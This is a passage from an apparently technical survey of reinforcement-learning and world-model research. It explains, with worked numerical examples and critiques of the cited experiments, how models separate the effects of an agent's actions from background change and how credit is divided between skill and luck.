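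A weaker response to irrelevant changes doesn't guarantee better control. In a separate comparison, removing the calibration term raised the response to shifted frames from about 0.1 to 0.64, but reduced the error in following actions from 17.2 to 16.1 pixels.

These tests show quite directly that the action signal is contaminated, because the researchers know that no action took place. They provide weaker evidence about the cause. Pairs of identical frames are unusual in real video, so part of the original response of 0.527 may be due to a lack of similar training data. The tests with different robot commands can't separate the contamination from other errors in the world model.

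### Convincing videos and poor choices

A simple way to check a world model that generates video is to see whether the video looks right. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested how well this check works. Their planner generates a video for each possible action, judges from the video how close the result is to the goal, and picks the action that seems to get closest. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

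In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the pixel accuracy of a model's videos had almost no correlation with the regret of its decisions (about −0.03). The 22% of decisions with the most accurate videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. In another comparison, the standard model produced more realistic videos than an improved one, but its regret was 3.1 times higher. Wei and colleagues likewise found that pixel accuracy explained only 14% of the variation in how well their models followed actions.

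Kim and colleagues propose a certificate that compares the planner with a fixed alternative action:

certificate = predicted gain − model error × difference in support

The last factor grows when the planner or the alternative uses actions that are rare in the data. Suppose there are only two actions and the planner always picks the rarer one. The model predicts a gain of 0.3 over the common action, and the model error is 0.1. If p is the share of recordings with the rarer action, the difference in support is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). For p = 25% this is 2.3, so the certificate is 0.3 − 0.23 = 0.07 and the plan passes. For p = 0.5% it is 14.2, so the certificate is about −1.1 and the predicted gain is weak evidence for the plan.

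On the block-pushing task, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. Among a single model's decisions, the certificate correlated with regret at −0.40, which is useful but far from perfect.

The researchers also varied support directly by changing how often the recorded policy departed from its default action. Averaged over four tasks, the standard model's regret rose from 0.13 when 25% of the recordings departed from the default to 0.26 when 5% did and 0.69 when 0.5% did.

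The best remedy depended on how rare the actions were in the training data. On the block-pushing task, giving rare actions more weight in training lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 at the 5% level but had no effect at 0.5%. Considering more candidate actions didn't help at 0.5% either. At that level, collecting 300 new recordings of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while collecting 300 more from the old policy reduced it only to 0.38.

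This is the clearest of these experiments on missing support, because the researchers varied support deliberately. Their remedies also help to distinguish missing support from plain model error. The experiment doesn't test confounding, since Kim and colleagues assume that the effects of actions are identifiable. For example, if an unrecorded wet slope had made a push look too effective, the certificate wouldn't reveal this, because its estimate of the model's error would come from the same kind of recordings.

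## Experiments that separate action effects from world effects

Most of the world models in these experiments learned only from the total change from one moment to the next. Other researchers have modified the training so that a learner treats the effects of its actions separately from what would happen anyway.

### Parts of the world that actions can't reach

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gave an early formal version of this separation. Its main example is a mobile phone network whose operator chooses the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. The operator wants to minimize the number of users with low bandwidth, but that number depends heavily on how many customers are active, which the operator doesn't control.

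They split the state of the world into an exogenous part x, which actions can't affect even indirectly, and an endogenous part e, which they can:

P(e', x' | e, x, a) = P(x' | x) × P(e' | e, x, a)

The factor for x' contains neither e nor the action a. The influence can run the other way, so the number of customers may still affect e. Suppose the reward also splits into a sum, r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). Then the best total reward over the next h steps splits too:

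V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo is the same whatever the agent does, so any policy that maximises the endogenous reward also maximises the whole reward. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, r_exo is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With more steps left, the future exogenous reward depends only on x, so it doesn't affect the choice either.

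This result allows the agent to drop the exogenous reward but not the exogenous state. For example, a self-driving car on its way to an office can ignore the part of the day's delay that is the same on every route, but not the traffic itself, because a jam on one road may change which route is best.

Dropping that reward can speed up learning because it removes noise. The number of trials needed to evaluate a policy grows with the variance of the total reward. If the exogenous reward has a variance of 4, the endogenous reward has a variance of 1 and the two are independent, the learner needs about a fifth as many trials without the exogenous part. In general, dropping it helps when

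Var(exogenous) > −2 × Cov(exogenous, endogenous)

Splitting the reward slows learning when its two parts tend to cancel each other out. Dietterich and colleagues tested such a case, where the left side of the theory's inequality was 0.235 and the right side was 0.388. As the theory predicts, an agent that knew the true split learned more slowly than one that used the whole reward.

When nobody knows the split in advance, their algorithms look for combinations of the recorded variables whose next value, given their current value, has almost no correlation with the action or the rest of the state. They then predict the reward from these combinations and train the agent on the part of the reward left over after subtracting the prediction. In a simulation of the phone network, based on five days of data from 105 cells, agents trained this way reached their full improvement after 165 steps. An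 ordinary agent had made 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

This method can't divide the block's 5 cm of movement on a slope between gravity and the push, because the block's position depends on both and so belongs entirely to e. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) makes an even stricter split, in which neither part influences the other. Rain that makes the slope slippery would then have to go in the same part as the block, although no action affects the rain.

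### A second output for the world's share

Zhang and colleagues, who define the world effect with a null action, divide the change itself. Their Decomposed World Model (DWM) adds a component to existing models such as LeWorldModel, the image model that had trouble planning around a block. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the basic design, which has a single target: the next image in compressed form. With the addition, the model works as follows:

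1. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state, a list of 192 numbers.
2. A predictor combines the last three latent states and actions into a summary r.
3. The main head, a small network, turns r into a prediction ẑ of the next latent state. The ordinary model stops here.
4. A world head turns the same r into ẑw, which should contain only the world's share. The action's share is the remainder, ẑa = ẑ − ẑw.

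The world head could still use the action, because r contains it. Training therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × contrastive loss + 0.5 × orthogonality loss

For the contrastive loss, the training procedure shuffles the actions among the examples in a batch but leaves each history as it was. Let u_i be the world head's output for history i with the real action, and v_i its output with the shuffled action, both scaled to length 1. The loss for that history is

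−log [ exp(u_i · v_i / 0.07) / Σ exp(u_i · v_j / 0.07) ]

where the sum runs over all histories j in the batch. The loss is low when the output hardly changes with the action but differs between histories. Without the comparison between histories, the world head could satisfy it by always giving the same output. The orthogonality loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between ẑw and ẑa, and it discourages the two from storing the same information.

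The planner uses only the main head, so the split can help it only by improving the encoder and predictor that both heads share.

Zhang and colleagues tested DWM on three standard tasks, to which they added motion that continues when the agent does nothing. In PushT-W, gravity pulls on the T-shaped block. In Reacher-W, a two-joint arm moves in a vertical plane and sags under its own weight. In TwoRoom-W, the agent drifts by a constant amount at every step. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples again around those, and repeats. The table shows how often it succeeded:

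| Task | Ordinary model, original task | Ordinary model, added motion | DWM, added motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Reacher | 82% | 60% | 70.7% |
| TwoRoom | 94% | 60% | 76.7% |

The average gain was 13.1 percentage points. Adding the world head to DINO-WM, a model with a pretrained image encoder, produced an average gain of 10.2 points. DWM also stayed ahead on PushT-W when gravity pulled in directions not seen in training (44% against 30%). On a harder task, catching a ball in a cup, success rose from 36.8% to 42.8%.

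The success rates in the table are imprecise because each comes from only 50 pairs of starting points and goals, and the three repetitions vary the planner's random choices but not the training. The 12-point gain on PushT-W means the planner succeeded on six more pairs. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 points if the two models had faced separate sets of 50 pairs, but they faced the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. The gains also appear on all three tasks with both base models, which is hard to explain by chance. The evidence that both penalties are necessary is weaker, because removing the orthogonality loss lowered success on PushT-W from 44% to 40%, a difference of two pairs.

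It is also unclear whether the world head learns the world effect as Zhang and colleagues define it. Neither penalty uses the null action. A world head that labelled the current state without predicting any movement would also produce outputs that don't depend on the action and that differ between histories. Real action and world effects also don't have to be at right angles, since gravity and a downhill push move a block in the same direction. When the researchers varied the action on PushT-W, the variance of the world head's output was 0.2% of the main head's. This shows that the world head's output barely depends on the action, but not that it predicts where the block would slide on its own.

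### How much of the fall comes from a harder task

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall from 94% to 32% to the single training target. But gravity also makes the task harder, because an attempt at PushT-W succeeds only if the block is in the right place at the final step. A block that arrives early stays there on a flat table but slides away on a slope. The fall was much smaller on Reacher-W and TwoRoom-W, where reaching the goal at any time is enough. The training data may matter too, because the PushT-W recordings come from a random policy, while the standard PushT data come from demonstrations.

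DWM was tested on the same tasks with the same planner, so its results give a rough lower limit on how much of the fall came from the model. DWM recovered 12 of the 62 points lost on PushT-W, about a fifth, and about half of the fall on each of the other two tasks. The rest could come from the harder task, DWM's remaining errors, or both.

Something besides model error also seems to limit planning on PushT-W. DWM's one-step prediction error was 90% lower than the ordinary model's (0.038 against 0.372), yet the planner still failed more than half the time. This error is measured in each model's own latent space, so the comparison is only approximate. On Reacher-W, where the error is in radians, DWM's was about 30% lower.

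A planner can also fail with a good model because it never tries the right actions. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by taking a failed task with a known solution and having the model score that solution. The search was at fault if the solution scores better than everything the planner tried, and the model's scoring was at fault if a failed attempt scores better. On ordinary PushT, the search was responsible for 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with another model. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's attempts. The scoring rule itself separated successes from failures well on real outcomes there, but it did little better than chance on the model's predictions.

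Jia and colleagues didn't test PushT-W, so we don't know how many of the failures there come from search and how many from scoring. Another check would be to run the planner with the simulator instead of the learned model. If it then solved 60% of the PushT-W tasks, the task and the planner would account for 34 points of the 62-point fall. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a check. Their experiments support the claim that DWM helps, but not the claim that the whole fall comes from mixing action and world effects.

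### What idle steps can teach

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary model had seen too little of the block sliding by itself. They retrained it on PushT-W data in which 30% of the frames had a zero action. Planning success went from 32% to 30%, and they concluded that the problem was the training objective, not the data. This seems to conflict with Wilkins and Stathis, whose method learns the split from steps where the agent does nothing.

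Wilkins and Stathis train one network, f(x, a), to predict how the observation x will change after action a. They then calculate

world effect = f(x, null)

action effect = f(x, a) − f(x, null)

During training, the algorithm compares the sum of the two effects with the change that occurred. But the sum is

f(x, a) − f(x, null) + f(x, null) = f(x, a)

so the loss is the same as for an ordinary model that predicts the total change. The split comes entirely from querying the trained network a second time, with the null action. Idle steps matter because they are the only ones on which training corrects f(x, null) directly.

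The two results are compatible because idle steps help to measure the world effect, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether they help a planner. We have little reason to expect that they would, since a planner that only ranks actions doesn't need the baseline. A pusher that moves at random also misses the block much of the time, so the original recordings probably already included plenty of free sliding. The retrained model may have predicted the slide correctly whenever it received a zero action. We can't tell from its planning success whether it could separate the two effects.

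Wilkins and Stathis tried their method in three simulated environments:

- **Cartpole.** The agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The method correctly attributed the pull of gravity to the world, and found that a push immediately changes speeds but not positions.
- **Freeway.** In this video game, a chicken crosses a road. The method assigned the chicken's movement to the agent and the cars' movement to the world.
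- **Artificial Ape.** The agent turns its view while standing on a platform that also turns. When the two turned in opposite directions, the total change nearly vanished, but the method still recovered both movements. The platform's colour showed which way it would turn next, which made this easier.

The method assumes that the world's share is the same whichever action the agent takes, and that the agent chooses its actions based only on what it observes. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a human operator pushed more often on wet slopes and the recordings didn't show the wetness. Wilkins and Stathis didn't test whether the split improves planning.

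### Futures that share the same luck

If a planner needs only the differences between actions' outcomes, its model doesn't have to predict the part that all actions share. Chen, Wang and Li (2026) apply this idea in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*. For each action, their model predicts the outcome minus the average outcome over all actions. Corcoll and colleagues use the same average as their baseline.

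The training examples come from a simulator:

1. Save the state of the simulator and make one copy for each possible first action.
2. Run every copy for 12 steps. Only the first action differs. The later actions, which are random, and all other random events are the same in every copy.
3. Add up what happens in each copy, giving less weight to later steps.
4. Subtract the average over the copies, and train the model to predict what remains.

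Using the same random events in both copies can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a gust of wind shifts the block by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the difference between the effects of two actions has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If both copies get the same gust, its effect cancels and the measured difference has a variance of 1 cm². If each copy gets an independent gust, the variance is 1 + 2 × 100 = 201 cm², so a learner would need about 200 times as many examples for the same precision.

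Chen and colleagues tested the model on four simulated bodies: a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm, a running "cheetah" and a walker. They added a distractor to each body's 5 to 24 measurements, made of 64 numbers that drift at random whatever the agent does. They multiplied the distractor by six and mixed it with the measurements, so that a model couldn't remove it by ignoring some of its inputs.

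The test was to pick the best first action for a reward that no model had met in training. Each reward was a random weighting of the body's measurements. The table compares the new model with an ordinary world model of the same design, and with a value model that learned directly from 32 other rewards:

| Body | Random choice | Ordinary world model | Value model | Counterfactual Quotient Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
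| Cart and pole | 33% | 25% | 99% | 99.98% |
| Arm | 20% | 26% | 85% | 96% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 27% | 61% | 64% |
| Walker | 20% | 30% | 27% | 31% |

The ordinary world model learned almost nothing about what its actions did. On a scale where 1 is the error of a model that predicts no difference between actions, its error was between 1.02 and 1.65. The new model's error was close to 0 on the cart and the arm, 0.45 on the cheetah and 1.05 on the walker. Chen and colleagues treat the walker as a negative result.

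The test favours the new model in two ways. All the information has to pass through a bottleneck of eight numbers, and a model that also predicts the distractor can easily use up that space on it. A larger ordinary model might have had room for both the distractor and the action effects. The new model also learned from the matched copies, while the ordinary one learned to predict one step at a time. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary model on the same 12-step outcomes and subtract the average afterwards. The value model's results were close to the new model's, which suggests that learning action effects separately isn't essential, at least when training covers enough different rewards.

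The method needs a simulator that can return to the same state and replay the same random events, which is impossible with a physical robot or a fixed set of recordings. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative for ordinary recordings, in which a classifier guesses from the outcome which action came before it. Suppose a robot pushes at random in half of all runs, and 80% of the blocks that cross a line had received a push. Then

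0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6

so a push makes crossing the line 60% more likely than it is on average. They haven't tested this version.

Chen and colleagues also did not test the tasks' own rewards, such as running fast or swinging the pole upright. Their results cover only the choice of a first action, followed by random ones. A model of differences could show that pushing is better than waiting without showing that both end badly. Chen and colleagues write that safety monitoring, among other uses, may need this missing information. Methods for assigning credit subtract similar baselines from rewards.

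### More weight for what the action changes

World models that generate video have a related problem, because most of each frame is background. If every part of the frame counts equally in training, a model can get a low error without learning what happens where a gripper touches a cup. *CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary prediction target but gives more weight to the parts of the video that depend on the action.

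During training, they hide the action from the model in 10% of the examples, so that it also learns to predict without one. In the other examples, they add noise to the real video and have the model reconstruct it twice, with and without the action. The difference between the two reconstructions in each patch of the video gives a map of the action's effect. They divide this map by its average and use the result to weight the patches. If four patches have effects of 0, 0, 2 and 6, the average is 2 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The total weight is still 4, as in ordinary training. Patches with a weight of 0 still count in the examples without an action.

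The "null action" means that the action is withheld from the model, not that the operator does nothing. The model then averages over what the operator usually does, as a passive model does. If the operator always pushes when the gripper is next to a cup, supplying the action doesn't change the prediction, and the map shows no effect where the push matters most. The noisy video also contains traces of the real future, which already reflects the action. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast is therefore predictive, not an effect in the sense of do(a).

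They compared the method with ordinary training on four tasks, using the same video model and data. The overall score rose on all of them:

| Task | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (robot arm) | 57.66 | 61.79 |
| RoboTwin (two robot arms) | 62.35 | 63.13 |
| Camera control | 0.641 | 0.661 |
| PoseAnything (body poses) | 0.742 | 0.775 |

The separate measures are less consistent. Movement accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.85 on LIBERO but fell from 0.28 to 0.26 on RoboTwin. For camera control, the measure of how closely the video follows the commanded path fell from 0.62 to 0.55. If the model had learned more about its actions, these measures would be the most likely to improve.

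The gains also depend on two settings, how often to hide the action and how much noise to add. Fang and colleagues tried six combinations. For camera control, only the combination they adopted did better than ordinary training, and the other five scored between 0.54 and 0.62. On RoboTwin, two of the six did better than ordinary training. If they chose the settings using the same benchmarks, the reported gains are probably too high. The method also needs two extra predictions for most training examples, so each training step takes more computation.

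### A simulated infant and its mobile

In a classic developmental psychology experiment, a ribbon connects a baby's leg to a mobile above the cot, and the baby learns to kick with that leg. *From Kicking to Causality* (Xu and Triesch, 2025) recreates this with a simulated infant that can move or rest each of 12 joints at each step. Nothing connects the infant to the mobile for the first 500 steps. An invisible rope then ties one limb to the mobile for 1,500 steps and is removed for the last 500.

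No one tells the infant what to do, so it needs an internal reward for having an effect. Xu and Triesch compared several. One was the distance the mobile travelled, and another was the amount of change in what the infant saw. A third, the Causal Action Influence Score, compares two distributions of what the infant sees next:

score(a) = distance between p(h | a) and p(h)

Here h is a compressed image, p(h | a) is its distribution after action a, and p(h) is its distribution across everything the infant does. The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other.

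The infant learned to use the correct limb with all three rewards when nothing else could move the mobile. Xu and Triesch then applied a random force of 40 newtons to the mobile throughout the experiment. The mobile now moved a lot whatever the infant did, and the infant learned to use the correct limb only when the reward was the influence score.

They also added a reward for surprise, meaning the gap between what the infant expected to see and what it saw. The influence score then rose briefly after the rope disappeared, which led the infant to kick more for a while. Real infants do the same, and psychologists call it an extinction burst. Combining surprise with either of the other two rewards didn't produce a clear burst.

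One weakness of the score is that its baseline depends on how often the infant kicks. Suppose a kick shifts the mobile by 2 cm and the mobile stays still when the infant rests. If the infant kicks half the time, the average shift is 1 cm and the score for a kick is 2 − 1 = 1. If it kicks 90% of the time, the score is only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The reward for having an effect therefore shrinks as the infant kicks more often. Comparing a kick with resting would give 2 in both cases.

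The random force affects only the mobile and not the infant's decision to kick. It is therefore noise, like the exogenous reward in the phone network, although Xu and Triesch call it a confounding variable. If kicks still add to the mobile's movement on average, an infant with the simpler rewards could eventually find the right limb, though 1,500 steps weren't enough in this experiment.

The infant's excitement would be a confounder if it made the infant kick and also prompted a parent to shake the mobile. The mobile would then move more after kicks even without a rope. Because the score uses p(h | a) rather than p(h | do(a)), it would reward the infant for the parent's shaking.

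## Experiments on credit and luck

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out how much of each reward came from its own actions and how much from luck. If a robot tries a new grip and drops fewer cups, the grip may be better, or the cups may have been easier to hold.

### Comparing a reward with a baseline

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy a little after each attempt. Let G be the return, which is the total reward from the current step onwards, usually with less weight on later rewards. After the agent takes action a in state s, the update is

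update = (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The second factor is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make action a more likely. If the return G is above the baseline b, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action, and if G is below b, it becomes less likely to.

Suppose an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, and they return 101 and 99. In a policy with a single parameter, the update multiplies the return by 0.5 for the better action and by −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the updates are 50.5 and −49.5. Their average of 0.5 favors the better action, but the agent needs many attempts to estimate it because the individual updates vary so much. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the return makes the update 0.5 whichever action the agent takes.

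The baseline leaves the average unchanged because the second factor averages to zero over the policy's choices. This holds only if b carries no information about which action the agent chose. The usual baseline is V(s), the average return from state s under the current policy.

### Skill and luck in one step

Let Q(s, a) be the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the step gives a reward r and leads to a new state s', and γ is the weight on later rewards, then

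skill = Q(s, a) − V(s)

luck = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a)

Suppose V is 4, Q is 5, and the reward plus the value of the new state comes to 9. The skill is 5 − 4 = 1 and the luck is 9 − 5 = 4. An agent that compares the outcome only with V credits the action with all 5. The luck averages out over many attempts, so this mistake slows learning but doesn't bias the result.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) illustrates the split with two people who buy lottery tickets. Both choices of numbers have the same expected value, so the winner's prize is due entirely to luck. The paper treats nature as a second player that picks the next state after the agent picks an action. Luck is how much better or worse nature's move was than its average move. The paper's version uses the expected reward for r, so all the luck comes from the next state.

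The terms add up to the whole return:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ × (skill at step t + luck at step t)

This is because each step adds the value of the new state and the following step subtracts it. Suppose the example continues for one more step, with γ = 1 and no reward so far. The new state has a value of 9. The agent makes a poor choice with a Q of 7, and the final reward is 6. The second step has a skill of 7 − 9 = −2 and a luck of 6 − 7 = −1, so the return is 4 + 1 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 6.

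To learn the split from data, Pan and Schölkopf train a network so that the right-hand side matches the observed returns. Many splits would fit, so they add two constraints. Skill must average zero over the policy's actions in each state, and luck must average zero over the states that can follow each action. If the data include every possible transition, only the true split meets both. The second constraint requires the probabilities of the next states, so the method must also learn a separate model to predict them.

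The experiments used five simplified Atari games and data from earlier versions of the policy. In the games without randomness, dropping the luck term made no difference, as expected. In the games with randomness, agents without the luck term scored lower, and agents without either term scored lower still.

"Skill" here compares an action with the policy's own average, so an expert who always makes the same excellent move has a skill of zero at every step. Skill also ignores the action's actual outcome. If an agent calls heads on a fair coin and wins, the call has a skill of zero because heads and tails have the same expected value. A counterfactual account of credit would also consider that tails would have lost on that toss.

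### Baselines that use hindsight

A baseline can remove much of the luck if it includes things the agent learned only afterwards. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. Alice expected an even game, so with an ordinary baseline the win is better than expected and reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. A team with Megan would nearly always win, so if the baseline includes Megan's ability, the credit for Alice's play falls to about zero.

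This is legitimate because Alice's play didn't make Megan good. In general, let Φ be a summary of later events. The baseline V(s, Φ) leaves the average update correct if

P(a | s, Φ) = π(a | s)

so that someone who knew Φ could guess the action no better than someone who knew only the policy. Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the credit estimate varies no more than it does with the ordinary baseline.

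A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. Let a good action always return 1 and a bad one always return 0, with each chosen half the time, so that luck plays no part. The summary Φ is a signal that matches the action 80% of the time. When the signal indicates the good action, the average return is 0.8, and otherwise it is 0.2. After a good action, the baseline therefore averages

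0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the action gets a credit of 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The bad action gets −0.32 by the same calculation. The difference between them comes out as 0.64, although it is really 1.

| How often the signal matches the action | Credited difference |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the baseline explains the whole outcome and the agent learns nothing. It behaves as if chance controlled everything, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. Multiplying the baseline by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ) can correct the bias, but this adds variance and isn't possible when the signal rules out an action completely.

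The method instead learns a suitable Φ. One network takes the whole trajectory as input and produces a summary that helps to predict the return. Another network predicts the action from that summary, and training penalizes the first network whenever the summary improves this prediction.

The first experiment used a one-step task in which the agent has to match a number and random noise corrupts the reward. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. However, the new method did worse when there was very little noise, because the summary still contained traces of the action and the agent therefore attributed some of the reward it had earned to chance. Weakening the penalty made this problem much worse.

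A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for 1 point. The apples were worth 1 point each in some episodes and 10 each in others, so collecting them all earned 10 or 100 points, while using the key added only 1. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned to open it quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

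### Policies that copy lucky gambles

Some agents, such as Decision Transformer, learn from recordings to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the agent carries out the action it predicts. But the recordings with high returns include some in which somebody took a bad gamble and won.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use an example with three actions, each of which appears in a third of the recordings. One is safe and always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losses average −6. The third is a different gamble that never returns exactly 1. Among the recordings with a return of 1,

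P(gamble | return = 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

An agent that is asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and on average it gets

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

More recordings wouldn't help, because these probabilities are already exact. Paster and colleagues saw the same thing in a short version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent came no closer to the return they asked for when it had 20 times as much data.

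The error resembles treating one's own action as evidence. Asking for a return of 1 amounts to assuming that the gamble will succeed, which the agent can't control. Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent reliably reaches a goal only if the goal doesn't help predict the next state once the history and actions are known. This mirrors the rule for hindsight baselines, which should include the luck but reveal nothing about the action. A target should describe the behaviour without revealing the luck.

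Their fix, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that satisfy this rule as nearly as possible, and replaces each recording's return with its group's average. The winning and losing runs of a gamble then go into the same group and get the same poor label. ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for Decision Transformer. On 2048 it scored 0.81 compared with 0.57, with only three training runs per method.

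In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found an error in the original proof. Paster and colleagues then corrected it by requiring the policy to remember the whole history. Yang and colleagues also object that two quite different behaviours can have the same average return, and asking for that average then produces a mixture of the two.

Their own repair drops the return as an instruction. It gives each recording a code z that describes what the agent went on to do, under two constraints:

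I(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0

I(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The method also learns the average return for each code. When the agent acts, it samples many codes and follows the one with the highest average.

In one example, one action returns 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. An agent asked for a return of 100 picks the first action and gets 1 on average. Under the constraints, the code can record which action was taken but not whether it returned 100. The codes for the two actions therefore have average returns of 1 and 10, and the agent picks the second action.

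Yang and colleagues prove that the agent earns the average return attached to its code. The proof assumes that training is perfect and that rewards and next states follow the same probabilities in the recordings as in the world.

One experiment tested the method on a choice between two arms that pay either 1 or nothing. In the hardest version, the good arm pays 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the recordings, while the bad arm pays 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Payouts from each arm therefore make up 9% of all recordings, so an agent asked for a payout picks each arm half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The repaired agent earned close to the best possible average of 0.9. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, the repair made little difference when the recordings came from a fairly good policy. It helped most when many of the recorded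 actions were random.

### Replaying a run with the same luck

Another way to remove luck is to ask what would have happened on the same day with a different action. *Look Back* turns this question into a policy gradient method:

1. The agent completes a real run.
2. From a state in that run, a simulator or learned model produces several alternative runs. The agent draws new actions from its policy, but the random events stay the same.
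3. The baseline for each run is the average return of the others.

The standard version of this method also compares a run with alternatives that start from the same state, but luck differs between the alternatives. In a replay, luck that affects every run equally cancels out, as the gust of wind did when it hit both simulated copies of the block.

The update is correct on average under three conditions. The random events have to be independent of each other and of the randomness in the agent's choices, and their probabilities can't depend on the policy. The replays have to be exact. The agent has to draw its new actions afresh.

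The model has to give the right probabilities for what follows each action, but it doesn't have to be the true causal model. Two models that do this may give different answers for how much a push added on a particular run, as they did for the block on the slope, but a replay under either gives the right update on average. Learning a good policy is therefore easier than finding out what an action did on a particular run.

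The choice of causal model does affect how noisy the updates are. Let V(u) be the average return over the policy's actions when the luck is u. Two quantities matter:

- σ_luck is the standard deviation of V(u), which measures luck that helps or hurts whatever the agent does.
- σ_inter measures how much the relative merits of the actions depend on the luck.

With m runs in each comparison, replaying is guaranteed to reduce the noise relative to independent runs if

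σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter

For the four runs used in the experiments, the first quantity has to be at least 3.8 times the second.

Replaying can backfire when the agent is calling a coin toss. One of the two possible calls wins however the coin lands, so σ_luck is zero. Suppose the agent compares one real toss with one replay, and the two calls differ. With the same coin, one call wins and the other loses, so the agent always makes an update, but in a random direction. With separate coins, the two calls have the same result half the time, and then the agent makes no update. Replaying therefore doubles the variance compared with using separate coins.

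Exact replays need a simulator that can repeat its random events. Without one, a learned model has to generate the replays. If a simulator is available for training, the model can learn from pairs of outcomes that share the same random events. Otherwise, *Look Back* starts from an ordinary diffusion model, which generates the next image from random noise. The method works out which noise would have produced the image that actually followed, then generates a new image from the same noise with a different action.

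The first experiment was another number-matching task with a noisy outcome. As the noise grew, the standard policy gradients deteriorated quickly. The hindsight method of Mesnard and colleagues did better but varied a lot between training runs, and replaying learned faster and more steadily. In a second experiment, several agents shared one reward, so each agent's luck consisted of what the others did. With ten agents, exact replays would need 31 interactions with the environment for every update, and the hindsight method beat them when both used the same number of interactions. A learned replay model needed only one interaction per update and beat the hindsight method.

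The third experiment used the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The replay model came from ordinary recordings. When it imagined a different action, the obstacles changed much less than in an ordinary world model's prediction, with a pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57. The table gives averages over 15 training runs:

| Comparison runs | Obstacles hit | Survival time |
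|---|---|---|
| Simulator, new luck | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Simulator, same luck | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Learned world model, new luck | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Learned replay model, same luck | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Replaying seems to halve the collisions, but the spread in the first row is twice the average. If the ± figures are standard deviations, one failed run that hit about 59% of the obstacles and 14 others that hit about 3.6% would explain that row. The survival times also fit this explanation. So the result is better evidence that replaying prevents occasional failures than that it makes a typical agent play better.

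### Sharing credit among many actions

Measuring credit by changing one action at a time gives misleading totals when actions depend on each other. If opening a door requires both fetching a key and turning it, removing either action loses the whole reward, so each gets full credit and the credits add up to twice the reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The rule credits each action with the average loss from replacing it, taken over every order in which the actions could be replaced.

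The main test is a task with 100 steps. The first action leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does. None of the other actions affect the reward.

Take an untrained agent that chooses at random, and suppose it entered the skill branch and happened to get the last action right. Leaving aside discounting and noise, replacing its actions with new random ones has these effects:

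| Actions replaced | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

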